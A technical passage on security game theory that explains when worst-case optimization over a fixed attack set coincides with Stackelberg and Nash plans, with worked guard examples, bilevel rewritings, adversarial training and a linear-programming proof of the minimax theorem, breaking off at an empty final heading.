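# When Worst-Case Optimization over a Fixed Attack Set Gives the Same Answer as a Stackelberg Equilibrium

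## The defender, the attacker and the ways to plan

A defender has to prepare before an attack comes. For example, an airport authority decides where to post its guards, and an engineer decides how to train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, so that doctored pictures do not fool it. Game theory and optimization offer two main methods for such decisions. In worst-case optimization, the defender specifies a set of attacks, works out the largest loss that any of them could cause under each possible defence, and picks the defence whose largest loss is smallest. In a Stackelberg model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender uses the attacker's goals to predict which attack the attacker would choose in reply to each defence, and picks the defence that does best against its predicted reply.

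The two methods sometimes produce the same defence and sometimes very different ones. A worst-case plan requires the defender to know which attacks are possible and how much harm each would do. A Stackelberg plan also requires knowing the attacker's motives. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the defender cannot compute a Stackelberg plan without the attacker's payoffs, which defenders generally do not know exactly in practice. When the methods agree, the defender does not need to estimate those payoffs. When they differ, a worst-case planner may protect against attacks that nobody wants to make, while a Stackelberg planner who has misjudged the attacker may leave the actual target underprotected.

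### One guard and two sites

Suppose one guard must protect two sites, A and B. The guard spends the night at A with probability x and at B with probability 1 − x. The defender loses nothing from an attack on a guarded site, but loses 10 from an attack on A when it is unguarded and 6 from an attack on B when it is unguarded. The defender's expected loss is therefore 10(1 − x) from an attack on A and 6x from an attack on B.

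These numbers are the defender's *loss*, which it wants to keep small. Its *payoff* is minus the loss. L(x, y) is the loss when the defender chooses defence x and the attacker chooses attack y. The attacker has its own payoff, V(x, y), which the figures 10 and 6 do not determine. The *attack set* Y contains the attacks that the defender plans for, here {A, B}. It is *fixed*, meaning that the same two attacks are possible whatever x the defender picks.

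A *pure strategy* is one definite action, such as keeping the guard at A every night (x = 1). A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure ones, so that x = 1/2 describes a guard whose post depends each night on a fair coin. If the defender plays the pure defence d with probability x(d), its expected loss against attack y is

$$L(x,y)=\sum_d x(d)\,L(d,y),$$

an average of the losses from the pure defences, weighted by how often the defender uses each.

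An attacker who observes a mixed strategy learns the probabilities but not which action was drawn. Conitzer (2016) explains why this matters in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. If the attacker could see where the guard was posted each night, randomizing would gain the defender nothing, because the attacker would respond to the actual post. The defender might as well always use its best pure strategy.

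A game is *zero-sum* when the attacker's payoff equals the defender's loss, V(x, y) = L(x, y) for every x and y. In a *general-sum* game, V can be any function. Korzhyk and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bier, argue that games against real attackers tend not to be zero-sum because the cost of mounting an attack and the propaganda value of a target may matter a lot to the attacker but little to the defender.

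### Planning for the worst case

The *worst-case plan* is the defence that solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in Y}\ L(x,y),$$

where X is the set of available defences, for the guard all the numbers from 0 to 1. The inner maximum is the damage from the most harmful attack on a given defence, and the outer minimum selects the defence for which that damage is least. In payoff terms the same plan solves

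$$\max_{x\in X}\ \min_{y\in Y}\ \bigl(-L(x,y)\bigr),$$

which is why game theorists call it the *maximin* strategy. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, their course slides, call the payoff that it guarantees the player's safety level. There is no need to consider attackers who randomize: an average of several losses never exceeds the largest of them.

The guard chooses x to minimize the larger of 10(1 − x) and 6x. With a fair coin (x = 1/2), the two losses are 5 and 3, so the worst case is 5. The guard can check whether another x gives a lower worst case by comparing two straight lines, without using the attacker's preferences.

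Researchers in robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions of this type, call the attack set an uncertainty set, and often there is no attacker. As Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) observe in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, the "second player" usually stands for unknown quantities, and its only objective is to harm the decision maker.

### Predicting the attacker's reply

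A *best response* is an action that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the other player does. The attacker's best responses to a defence x form the set

$$\mathrm{BR}(x)=\arg\max_{y\in Y} V(x,y),$$

that is, the attacks the attacker likes best once it knows x. Against the fair-coin guard, an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible goes to A and costs the defender 5. An attacker who for some reason of its own prefers B costs the defender 3.

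In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender commits to a defence, knowing that the attacker will observe it and best-respond. The commitment must be binding, because a defender that could change its defence after the attacker moved would often want to, and the attacker would expect this.

The definition is incomplete as long as the attacker may have several best responses. Under *strong* tie-breaking an indifferent attacker picks what suits the defender best, and the defender solves

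$$\min_{x\in X}\ \min_{y\in \mathrm{BR}(x)} L(x,y).$$

Under *weak* tie-breaking the indifferent attacker picks what suits the defender worst, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in \mathrm{BR}(x)} L(x,y).$$

Optimization researchers call these the optimistic and pessimistic formulations. They call the whole family of problems *bilevel* because one optimization problem is nested inside another.

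The tie-breaking rule can decide whether a best defence exists. Salas (2025) gives an example in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. The leader, in the defender's role, picks any number x. The follower, in the attacker's role, then picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy, and the leader loses |x| + y. The follower chooses y = 0 if x is negative and y = 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x = 0. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader picks x = 0 and loses nothing. If the follower breaks it against the leader, the leader loses 1 at x = 0, but only 0.01 at x = −0.01 and 0.001 at x = −0.001. The loss keeps shrinking as x approaches 0 from below but never reaches 0, so no choice is best.

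In most games, how the attacker breaks ties is a technicality. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the defender can usually alter its strategy slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the tied attack that is best for the defender. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that the payoffs a committing player can end up with form an interval, and that in generic games, those without coincidences among the payoffs, this interval is a single value.

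Set beside each other, the worst-case formula and the weak Stackelberg formula differ in only one place. The worst-case planner maximizes the loss over all of Y, the Stackelberg planner over BR(x), a part of Y that shifts as the defence changes. Goerigk and colleagues credit earlier work with the observation that a pessimistic bilevel problem is a robust problem whose uncertainty set depends on the decision. So the comparison between the methods comes down to whether a fixed attack set can stand in for a moving one. One inequality holds without any further condition. Since BR(x) lies inside Y, for every defence x

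$$\min_{y\in \mathrm{BR}(x)} L(x,y)\ \le\ \max_{y\in \mathrm{BR}(x)} L(x,y)\ \le\ \max_{y\in Y} L(x,y).$$

The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the defender's loss, whatever the attacker's goal, provided that Y contains every attack the attacker can make.

A worst-case problem can be rewritten as a Stackelberg problem if its worst and best cases are attained. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025) proves that the min-max robust solutions are then exactly the pessimistic solutions of a suitably constructed bilevel problem. This helps people who write algorithms, but it does not settle whether the worst-case plan is right against a particular attacker, because the attacker in the constructed problem need not resemble the real one. Goerigk and colleagues caution that a bilevel problem does not in general reduce to a robust one, because its second objective can be arbitrary.

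### When neither side sees the other's choice

Sometimes the attacker cannot watch the defence first. Surveillance costs money, and officers may work under cover. The standard model for such cases is the *Nash equilibrium*: a pair of strategies, x\* for the defender and q\* for the attacker, chosen without sight of each other, such that

$$L(x^*,q^*)\le L(x,q^*)\ \text{for all } x, \qquad V(x^*,q^*)\ge V(x^*,q)\ \text{for all } q.$$

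In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Here q may be a mixed strategy over attacks, with the losses and payoffs averaged accordingly. Unlike in the Stackelberg model, the attacker cannot see the defence, so it must know the defender's payoffs to work out what the defender will do. Korzhyk and colleagues think this assumption is much harder to justify in practice.

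Von Stackelberg studied competition between two firms, and Salas calculates their profits. When both firms choose their output at the same time, each earns 1/9 of a quantity that depends on price and cost. When one firm commits first and the other reacts, the leader raises its output by half and earns 1/8 of that quantity, while the follower earns 1/16. The payoff functions are the same in both cases, so the profits differ only because of what each firm knows when it chooses.

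One more defence needs a name. The *attacker-minimax strategy* solves

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{y\in Y}\ V(x,y),$$

and so holds the attacker's best achievable payoff as low as possible. It looks almost identical to the worst-case plan, and the vocabulary invites confusion, because people use "minimax" for both. In a zero-sum game the two are the same, since V and L are the same function. Otherwise they can part company, as a game from Korzhyk and colleagues demonstrates. One guard can cover one of three targets. The attacker gains 1 by hitting any uncovered target and nothing by hitting a covered one. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing if it misses. To hold the attacker down, the defender covers each target a third of the time. To secure its own payoff, it covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, because then an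 attack on any of them brings it the same expected payoff, 6/11. Under equal coverage an attack on the first target would bring it only 1/3.

### Two separate comparisons

Two questions about these plans often run together, although they concern different assumptions:

- Does the worst-case plan equal the Stackelberg plan? In both, the attacker may see the defence before acting. What changes is whether the defender takes the attacker's goals into account.
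- Does the Stackelberg plan equal the Nash plan? In both, the defender takes the attacker's goals into account. What changes is whether the attacker sees the defence before acting.

A defender's Stackelberg strategy can match its Nash strategy without matching its worst-case plan. In the three-target game, the attacker-minimax strategy, a third on each target, is the defender's only Stackelberg strategy and its only Nash strategy, by a theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues. The defender can therefore use it whether or not the attacker is watching. The worst-case plan, however, is a different defence.

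Conitzer uses a small game in which commitment does change the outcome. The defender chooses a row, the attacker chooses a column, and each cell lists the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the defender plays Up, which gives it a higher payoff than Down in either column. The attacker expects this and plays Left, so the defender gets 1. If the defender can commit to Down, the attacker prefers Right and the defender gets 2. The defender does better still by committing to a mixture with slightly more than half the weight on Down. The attacker still prefers Right, and the defender's payoff approaches 2.5 as the weight on Down falls toward one half. At exactly one half, the defender gets 2.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The worst-case plan is Up, since Up guarantees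 1 and any weight on Down lowers that guarantee. The worst-case plan is therefore the same as the Nash plan, and the Stackelberg plan differs from both. In finite two-player zero-sum games, all of these definitions give the same answer.

Two fields supply most of the evidence on how these comparisons turn out. In patrol scheduling, programs such as ARMOR, which helps police at Los Angeles International Airport to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and IRIS, which assigns United States air marshals to flights, compute Stackelberg plans for defenders with more targets than guards. In adversarial training, engineers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail, and so work on a worst-case problem, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trace back to the statistician Wald and write, up to a change of letters, as

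$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,c)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,c)\Bigr].$$

The defence is the model's parameters θ. The input, such as a picture, is u, its correct label is c, and the attacker's change to it is δ. The model's loss is ℓ, which is averaged over the data. The fixed attack set S might allow every change that shifts no pixel by more than a given amount. S limits what the attacker can do, but the formula has no term for what the attacker wants.

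## When the attacker's gain is the defender's loss

Suppose the attacker wants only to hurt the defender, so that V(x, y) = L(x, y) for every defence x and attack y. Its best responses to x are then the attacks that do the most damage, which are the same attacks that a worst-case planner looks for when it evaluates x. Write W(x) for the largest loss at x and W\* for the smallest value that W takes:

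$$W(x)=\max_{y\in Y}L(x,y),\qquad W^*=\min_{x\in X}W(x).$$

Every best response to x gives the defender a loss of exactly W(x). A defender who commits first and predicts the attacker's reply therefore minimizes W(x). This is the worst-case problem, so the two methods have the same solutions.

For the guard with two sites, the losses 10(1 − x) and 6x are equal at x = 5/8, where both are 3.75. With less time at A, an attack on A causes a loss above 3.75, and with more time at A, an attack on B does. The worst-case plan is therefore x = 5/8, and W\* = 3.75. An attacker who knows x and wants to do as much damage as possible also cannot cause a loss above 3.75 against this plan.

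This argument does not need a minimax theorem, which tells us when the minimum and maximum can be swapped. Suppose the guard cannot randomize and must stand at the same site every night. If it stands at A, the attacker hits B and the loss is 6. If it stands at B, the attacker hits A and the loss is 10. The worst-case plan is therefore to stand at A and lose 6. If the attacker had to commit first, the guard would go to the chosen site and lose nothing. The order of moves changes the loss by 6, but the worst-case plan still equals the Stackelberg plan because the defender moves first in both.

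*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) treats standard adversarial training as a sequential game of this kind, in which the classifier is chosen first and the noise second. If the loss is continuous and the sets both players choose from are closed and bounded, the first player always has an optimal choice, even when no Nash equilibrium exists.

### Why ties do no harm

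If an attacker in a zero-sum game is indifferent between two attacks, both cause the defender the same loss, so the strong and weak tie-breaking rules give the same loss at every x. Salas writes a zero-sum security game in leader-follower form, in which the defender gains the value of the attacked site if it guards that site and loses that value otherwise. He considers only the pessimistic formulation meaningful for this game, but the optimistic one would have the same value.

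*Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a more elaborate game. The defender of a control system chooses a safe set, a region of operating states in which the controller must keep the system. The attacker sees the region and then chooses, within a budget, how large a range of false signals to inject. The payoff is a margin that measures how far inside the region's boundary the controller can keep the system. A negative margin means the system can escape. The defender tries to maximize the margin and the attacker tries to minimize it.

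Their numerical example is a simplified model of frequency regulation in a power grid. The attacker divides a budget of 0.6 between signals that disturb the frequency and signals that disturb the mechanical power, and a unit of the power signal uses twice as much of the budget. The margin is a concave function of the attacker's allocation, so its minimum lies at one of three extremes: no attack, the whole budget on frequency, or the whole budget on power. Against the best region, for a controller that can observe disturbances and attacks as they happen, the margin is 0.9299 with no attack and 0.6436 with either concentrated attack. Both the attacker and the defender are therefore indifferent between the two concentrated attacks. Splitting the budget evenly would leave a margin of 0.7633, which is worse for the attacker.

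Because ties do not matter, Athanasopoulos and colleagues can replace the nested problem with ordinary linear programs (two in the grid example). The programs must still have the planner choose a region before seeing the attack. Finding the best region against each group of attacks separately and then combining the answers would amount to letting the planner switch regions after seeing the attack, and would generally overestimate the result. The evidence is a proof and a computation on a model with two state variables, with no trial on a working grid.

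### Rewriting robust problems as leader-follower problems

For worst-case problems that have no attacker, Goerigk and colleagues show that one can invent a follower, in two ways.

In the general problem, the decision maker minimizes a cost subject to several constraints, each of which must hold for every value of an unknown quantity in its own uncertainty set. The invented follower chooses the unknown quantities to maximize the sum of the constraint functions, where a positive value means a violation. Each constraint has its own unknown quantity, so maximizing the sum also maximizes every term. If the constraints hold at the follower's choice, they therefore hold throughout the uncertainty sets. The optimistic bilevel problem with this follower has the same solution as the robust problem.

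The construction needs a most harmful value to exist. Goerigk and colleagues give the example of minimizing x subject to −ux ≤ 1 for every u strictly between −2 and 2. The robust answer is x = −1/2. But the follower has no best choice unless x = 0, because it can always move u closer to 2 or −2 without reaching either. The leader-follower problem therefore allows only x = 0, which is the wrong answer. Continuous constraint functions and closed, bounded uncertainty sets exclude such cases.

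The other construction gives the follower a constant objective, which Goerigk and colleagues set to 42. The follower is then indifferent among all values in the uncertainty set, and pessimistic tie-breaking selects the one that is worst for the leader. This construction does not require closed and bounded sets, but it depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule. With optimistic tie-breaking, the leader would plan for the most favorable value in the set. The tie-breaking rule makes no difference when the follower's objective is to maximize the leader's loss.

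Two further kinds of robust problem have bilevel versions:

- In *worst-case regret* problems, the planner minimizes the difference between its loss and the smallest loss it could have had if it had known the unknown quantity in advance. The follower chooses both the unknown quantity and the decision that would have been best in hindsight. (The guard could have avoided any loss by knowing the target, so for the two sites regret and loss are the same.)
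- In *two-stage* problems, the planner makes a second decision after the uncertainty resolves. The follower takes that second decision and has the same objective as the leader, so it is an ally, and the worst case comes from the uncertainty between the two moves.

Goerigk and colleagues warn that worst-case planning can be too cautious when the opponent also has something to lose. In their example, a planner chooses x = 0 or x = 1 and wants x to be as small as possible. If x = 0, the opponent can make a move that leaves the planner with no feasible second decision. A worst-case planner must guard against that move and so chooses x = 1. But an opponent who also needs the last stage to work, such as a competitor who sells in the same market, would avoid that move, so the planner could choose x = 0.

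### Why the reverse direction generally fails

To turn a Stackelberg problem with an arbitrary attacker into a robust one, Goerigk and colleagues let the defender choose the attack as well. In the notation used here, the problem with strong tie-breaking becomes

$$\min_{x\in X,\;y\in Y} L(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(x,y)\ \ge\ V(x,y')\ \text{ for all } y'\in Y.$$

The constraint restricts the defender to attacks that the attacker likes at least as much as any other. This is a robust problem in form, and its uncertainty set is fixed if the attacker's options do not depend on x. But the worst case concerns the attacker's payoff V, not the defender's loss, so the defender has to know V. Under weak tie-breaking, the uncertainty set is BR(x), which changes with x, and describing it takes a formula for the attacker's highest achievable payoff at every x. Such a formula exists for some classes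 of problems, such as linear ones, but is usually unavailable.

Goerigk and colleagues did not prove that a better rewriting is impossible, and they expected a proof to need complexity theory. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) collects and extends results that settle one version of the question. A robust linear problem with continuous decisions and a fixed uncertainty set with flat faces is in P, meaning that a computer can solve it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Linear bilevel problems, in which the follower's options may depend on the leader's decision, are NP-complete. So unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every linear bilevel problem into a robust linear problem of this fixed kind. Poss and colleagues do give a rewriting, but it uses a set that changes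 with the leader's decision.

These results are about whole classes of problems, so in a particular game the worst-case plan may still be right against an attacker with its own goals.

### The exact condition

Let S(x) be the defender's loss at the attacker's best response to x, under whichever tie-breaking rule applies. Since the best response is one of the attacks in Y, S(x) ≤ W(x). The Stackelberg loss, the smallest value of S, equals W\* if and only if

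$$S(x)\ \ge\ W^*\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

To prove this, suppose the condition holds and let x̂ be a worst-case plan, so that W(x̂) = W\*. Then

$$W^*\ \le\ S(\hat x)\ \le\ W(\hat x)\ =\ W^*,$$

and so S(x̂) = W\*. No defence has a smaller S, because the condition forbids it. The Stackelberg loss is therefore W\*, and x̂ is a Stackelberg plan. Conversely, if S(x) < W\* for some x, the defender can commit to that x and lose less than W\*, so the two values differ.

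A simpler sufficient condition is that, at every x, the attacker's best response is also the most harmful attack. Strong tie-breaking requires this of every best response, while weak tie-breaking requires it of only one. Under this condition S(x) = W(x), which is never below W\*. Zero-sum attackers meet the condition. So does an attacker who must attack and whose payoff is the defender's loss minus a cost that is the same for every attack, because this attacker ranks the attacks as a zero-sum attacker would.

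Adding a third site, C, illustrates the conditions. The guard can't reach C, so the defender loses a fixed amount c if it is attacked, whatever x is. One type of attacker gains what the defender loses at A and B but gains only 1 at C. It never attacks C, because it can always gain at least 3.75 by attacking the better of A and B. Another type wants to attack only C.

| Loss at C | Attacker | W\* | Worst-case plans | Stackelberg loss | Stackelberg plans |
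|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | undervalues C | 3.75 | x = 5/8 | 3.75 | x = 5/8 |
| 5 | undervalues C | 5 | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 5/6 | 3.75 | x = 5/8 |
| 4 | wants only C | 4 | 3/5 ≤ x ≤ 2/3 | 4 | every x |

With c = 3, the game is not zero-sum, because the attacker gains 1 where the defender loses 3. The attacker still chooses the most harmful attack at every x, so the two methods give exactly the same answer.

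With c = 5, the condition fails, because at x = 5/8 the attacker inflicts a loss of only 3.75. The worst-case planner expects to lose 5 at C however it divides the guard's time, so it rates every x from 1/2 to 5/6 as equally good. If it chooses x = 1/2, the attacker hits A and the defender loses 5, which is 1.25 more than necessary.

With c = 4 and an attacker who wants only C, the exact condition holds although the simpler one does not. At x = 0 the most harmful attack is on A and would inflict a loss of 10, but the attacker chooses C and inflicts only 4, which equals W\*. Every x, including x = 0, is therefore a Stackelberg plan. If the defender has misjudged the attacker, x = 0 can lead to a loss of 10, whereas a worst-case plan never leads to a loss above 4. When the exact condition holds, a defender who picks the worst-case plan from among the Stackelberg plans gets this protection without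 losing more against the expected attacker.

### What else the identity assumes

Even when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the worst-case plan is the right one only under four further assumptions.

**The attack set is right.** Athanasopoulos and colleagues prove that removing options from the attacker never lowers the defender's computed value. An omission can therefore make the guarantee look better than it is, but never worse. For example, a guard who leaves out C when c = 5 computes a worst-case loss of 3.75 but can lose 5. Including an impossible attack inflates W\* and may lead to a plan that protects less well against the attacks that can happen.

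Worst-case optimization over a fixed attack set can give a different answer from the Stackelberg equilibrium when the defender's choice changes which attacks are possible. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) studies zero-sum games of this kind. In its example, the defender picks x between −1 and 1 to minimize the loss x² + y + 1, and the attacker then picks y between −1 and 1 to maximize it, subject to x + y ≤ 0. The attacker's best reply is y = −x, which gives a loss of x² − x + 1, so the defender does best with x = 1/2 and loses 3/4. A planner who treated the whole interval from −1 to 1 as a fixed attack set would ignore the fact that raising x rules out the most harmful attacks. The planner would prepare for y = 1, minimize x² + 2 and choose x = 0, expecting to lose 2. The actual loss would be 1, because at x = 0 the attacker cannot choose y above 0.

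**The attacker sees x.** *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) treats worst-case control as a game against nature, who moves after the controller and observes its action. This gives nature a weak second-mover advantage, meaning that seeing the action can help it but never hurts it. If the attacker can't see the defender's choice, the defender's guarantee still holds, but the actual loss may be smaller. For example, the guard who stands at A every night has a worst-case loss of 6, but an attacker who doesn't know where the guard stands may attack A and achieve nothing.

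**The attacker can find its best response.** With two sites, the attacker compares two numbers, but an attacker of an image classifier has to search through all permitted changes to a picture. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* says that solving min-max problems of this general type exactly is NP-hard. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) says that most uses in machine learning require the sequential reading, and hence a global solution of the inner maximization, while many algorithms look only for local solutions or points where the slope is zero. If the attacker stops at a weaker attack, the defender loses less than W(x), so its guarantee still holds. But if the defender's own search stops too early, the defender underestimates W(x), and a competent attacker can cause a larger loss than the defender planned for.

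## When the order of moves makes no difference

Against an attacker who gains exactly what the defender loses, the worst-case plan and the Stackelberg plan coincide because the defender moves first in both. A defender may not know the order of moves, however. The attacker may be unable to watch the guard, or may have to commit its own people first. Write q for a mixed attack. If neither player's choice restricts the other's options, then

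$$\max_{q}\min_{x} L(x,q)\ \le\ \min_{x}\max_{q} L(x,q).$$

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits first and the defender replies. The right side reverses this order. The inequality means that moving second never hurts the defender. The gap can be large. For example, when the guard must stand at one site and the attacker must pick one site, the left side is 0 and the right side is 6. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the gap is zero.

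### The guard who randomizes

John von Neumann proved the first such theorem in 1928, for bilinear functions on two finite-dimensional simplices (Sion, 1958, *On General Minimax Theorems*). In a game, each simplex is the set of one player's mixed strategies over a finite list of actions. The expected loss is bilinear because it is linear in the defender's probabilities for a fixed attack and linear in the attacker's for a fixed defence. The theorem therefore covers every finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, and both sides of the inequality equal one number, the *value* of the game.

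Let q now be the probability of an attack on A. The guard's expected loss is

$$L(x,q)=10q(1-x)+6(1-q)x.$$

A guard who commits first loses 3.75 at x = 5/8, as before. Suppose instead that the attacker commits first and the guard learns q. The guard then loses 6(1 − q) by staying at A and 10q by staying at B. The attacker wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, so it makes them equal, which gives q = 3/8 and a loss of 3.75 again. The attacker goes to A less often than to B, even though an unguarded attack does more damage at A, because otherwise the guard would stay at A.

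The losses below assume that both players choose as well as they can, and that whoever moves second knows the other's strategy.

| Who can randomize | Loss if the guard moves first | Loss if the attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 |
| Only the guard | 3.75 | 0 |
| Only the attacker | 6 | 3.75 |
| Both | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Randomizing helps only the player who moves first. It saves the guard 2.25 when the guard moves first and gains the attacker 3.75 when the attacker does. Once both players can randomize, the order of moves no longer matters.

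### A proof by linear programming

Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives the theorem from linear programming, the optimization of a linear function under linear constraints. Let M be the table of losses, with a row i for each attack and a column j for each pure defence. We can assume that every entry is positive, because adding the same constant to all of them shifts the value by that constant and changes no one's best strategy.

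The defender looks for the smallest number v such that some mixed strategy x keeps the expected loss at or below v against every attack. Divide everything by v and write a = x/v. The entries of a add up to 1/v, so a small v means a large sum:

$$\text{maximize }\sum_j a_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j M_{ij}a_j\le 1\ \text{ for all } i,\quad a\ge 0.$$

The attacker looks for the largest u such that some mixed attack q inflicts an expected loss of at least u whatever the defence. With b = q/u, the attacker's problem becomes

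$$\text{minimize }\sum_i b_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_iM_{ij}\ge 1\ \text{ for all } j,\quad b\ge 0.$$

For any a and b that satisfy these constraints,

$$\sum_j a_j\ \le\ \sum_{i,j} b_iM_{ij}a_j\ \le\ \sum_i b_i.$$

This is weak duality, the inequality u ≤ v from the beginning of this section. The theorem follows if some a and b have equal sums.

Suppose that no such pair exists. Then no non-negative a and b satisfy both sets of constraints together with Σb ≤ Σa. Farkas's lemma states that when a system of linear inequalities in non-negative variables has no solution, some non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality, combine the inequalities into a contradiction. Here the multipliers are two lists of numbers, â and b̂, and a single number t, with

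$$M\hat a\le t\mathbf 1,\qquad M^{\top}\hat b\ge t\mathbf 1,\qquad \sum_i\hat b_i<\sum_j\hat a_j,$$

where **1** is a column of ones. If t is positive, dividing â and b̂ by t gives a pair that satisfies the constraints and has Σb < Σa, which weak duality forbids. If t is zero, then Mâ ≤ 0. Since every entry of M is positive, â must be zero, and the last inequality would make a sum of non-negative numbers negative. Both cases are impossible, so a pair with equal sums exists and u = v.

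Two entries of M are zero in the guard's game, but the value is positive, so the division still works. Let a₁ be the defender's variable for a guard at A and a₂ the variable for a guard at B. The constraints are 6a₁ ≤ 1 for an attack on B and 10a₂ ≤ 1 for an attack on A. The best choice is a₁ = 1/6 and a₂ = 1/10, which sum to 4/15, so v = 15/4 = 3.75. Multiplying a₁ by v gives x = 5/8. The attacker's program gives weights of 1/10 on A and 1/6 on B, so q = 3/8.

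In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who conjectured that its duality theorem was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Dantzig's 1951 proof of duality from the minimax theorem needed an extra assumption, which von Stengel shows is so strong that the proof is nearly useless. Adler repaired the argument in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct proof.

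### One plan for every order of moves

Let x\* be a worst-case plan and q\* a mixed attack that guarantees the attacker the most. Since the two sides of the minimax equality are equal,

$$L(x^*,q^*)\ \le\ \max_q L(x^*,q)\ =\ \min_x L(x,q^*)\ \le\ L(x^*,q^*).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Neither player can gain by deviating, so (x\*, q\*) is a Nash equilibrium. Princeton University's *COS 521* lecture notes on algorithms use this argument to show that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

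Conversely, if (x′, q′) is a Nash equilibrium, then the largest loss at x′ is L(x′, q′), which is also the smallest loss that any defence achieves against q′. No defence can have a worst case below that, so x′ is a worst-case plan. In a finite zero-sum game, the defender's worst-case plans, Stackelberg plans and Nash strategies are therefore the same set. The defender can choose any of them without knowing whether the attacker will observe its choice. It also doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker will play, because each of its worst-case plans forms an equilibrium with each of the attacker's optimal strategies.

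Against x = 5/8, the guard loses 3.75 on average under every attack, so "always attack A" is a best response for the attacker. It is not a Nash strategy, since a guard who expected it would always guard A and lose nothing. A Stackelberg planner can still use it as the predicted reply, because the guard has already committed.

### Sion's conditions

Many defenders choose from infinitely many options, such as every possible setting of a controller. Sion extended the theorem to such cases. In the notation used here, his conditions are:

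- The set of defences and the set of attacks are convex and compact. (Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members; in finitely many dimensions, compact means closed and bounded.) If only one of the two sets is compact, the values are still equal, but a best choice may not exist for the other player.
- For a fixed attack, the loss is *quasi-convex* in the defence, which means that the defences with a loss of at most c form a convex set, whatever c is. It is also lower semicontinuous: the loss at a defence is never above the limit of the losses at defences that approach it.
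- For a fixed defence, the loss is *quasi-concave* in the attack, which means that the attacks with a loss of at least c form a convex set. It is also upper semicontinuous: the loss at an attack is never below the limit of the losses at attacks that approach it.

These conditions also cover randomization over infinitely many actions. If the original action sets are compact and the loss is continuous, the probability distributions over each set form a convex, compact set, and the expected loss is linear in each distribution.

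Sion gives an example in which the order of moves matters because a continuity condition fails. The attacker and the defender each pick a number from 0 to 1. The defender loses nothing if it picks 0 against an attack below 1/2, or 1 against an attack of 1/2 or more. Otherwise it loses 1. A defender who moves second always loses 0, and a defender who moves first always loses 1. The sets are convex and compact, and the loss is quasi-convex and quasi-concave as required. Only continuity fails, because when the defender picks 1, the loss is 1 for attacks just below 1/2 but 0 for an attack at exactly 1/2. Randomizing removes the gap here too. A defender who picks 0 or 1 with equal probability limits its expected loss to 1/2, and an attacker who picks 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability can guarantee an expected loss of 1/2.

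### Where the order matters after all

The third row of the table applies to a defender who cannot randomize over its defences, such as an authority that builds one wall or a company that releases one image classifier. Such a defender commits to a pure strategy, and an attacker who sees it may do more damage than one who had to move first. The worst-case plan is still the Stackelberg plan, but it need not be part of any Nash equilibrium.

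Dividing resources can leave the defender with a larger loss than randomizing when the loss is not convex in the defence. Suppose that the defender has a budget instead of a guard, spends a share x on A and the rest on B, and that a share s spent on a site stops an attack there with probability s², so half the budget stops only a quarter of the attacks. The losses are 10(1 − x²) at A and 6(1 − (1 − x)²) at B. The best split puts about 68% of the budget on A and leaves a worst-case loss of 5.38. If the attacker commits first, its best choice is to attack A with probability 3/8 and B otherwise. The defender then spends everything on one site and loses 3.75 on average. The defender could also keep its average loss to 3.75 when moving first if it could randomize each night, giving the whole budget to A with probability 5/8 and to B otherwise.

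The theorem can also fail when the attack set depends on the defence. In the example from Goktas and Greenwald, with a loss of x² + y + 1 and the constraint x + y ≤ 0, a defender who moves first loses 3/4. If the attacker moves first, it picks y = 1, which forces the defender to x = −1 and a loss of 3. The defender does worse by moving second because the attacker's choice now limits its options, so even the general inequality fails. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022) loosens the constraint to x + y ≤ 1, which gives a loss of 1.75 if the defender moves first and 2 if the attacker does. Goktas and Greenwald also show that, with a step size of 1, an algorithm that adjusts x as if the attack would stay fixed alternates between a value and its negative, averaging 0, while an algorithm that allows for the attack's reply averages the right defence, 1/2.

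### When nature chooses the distribution

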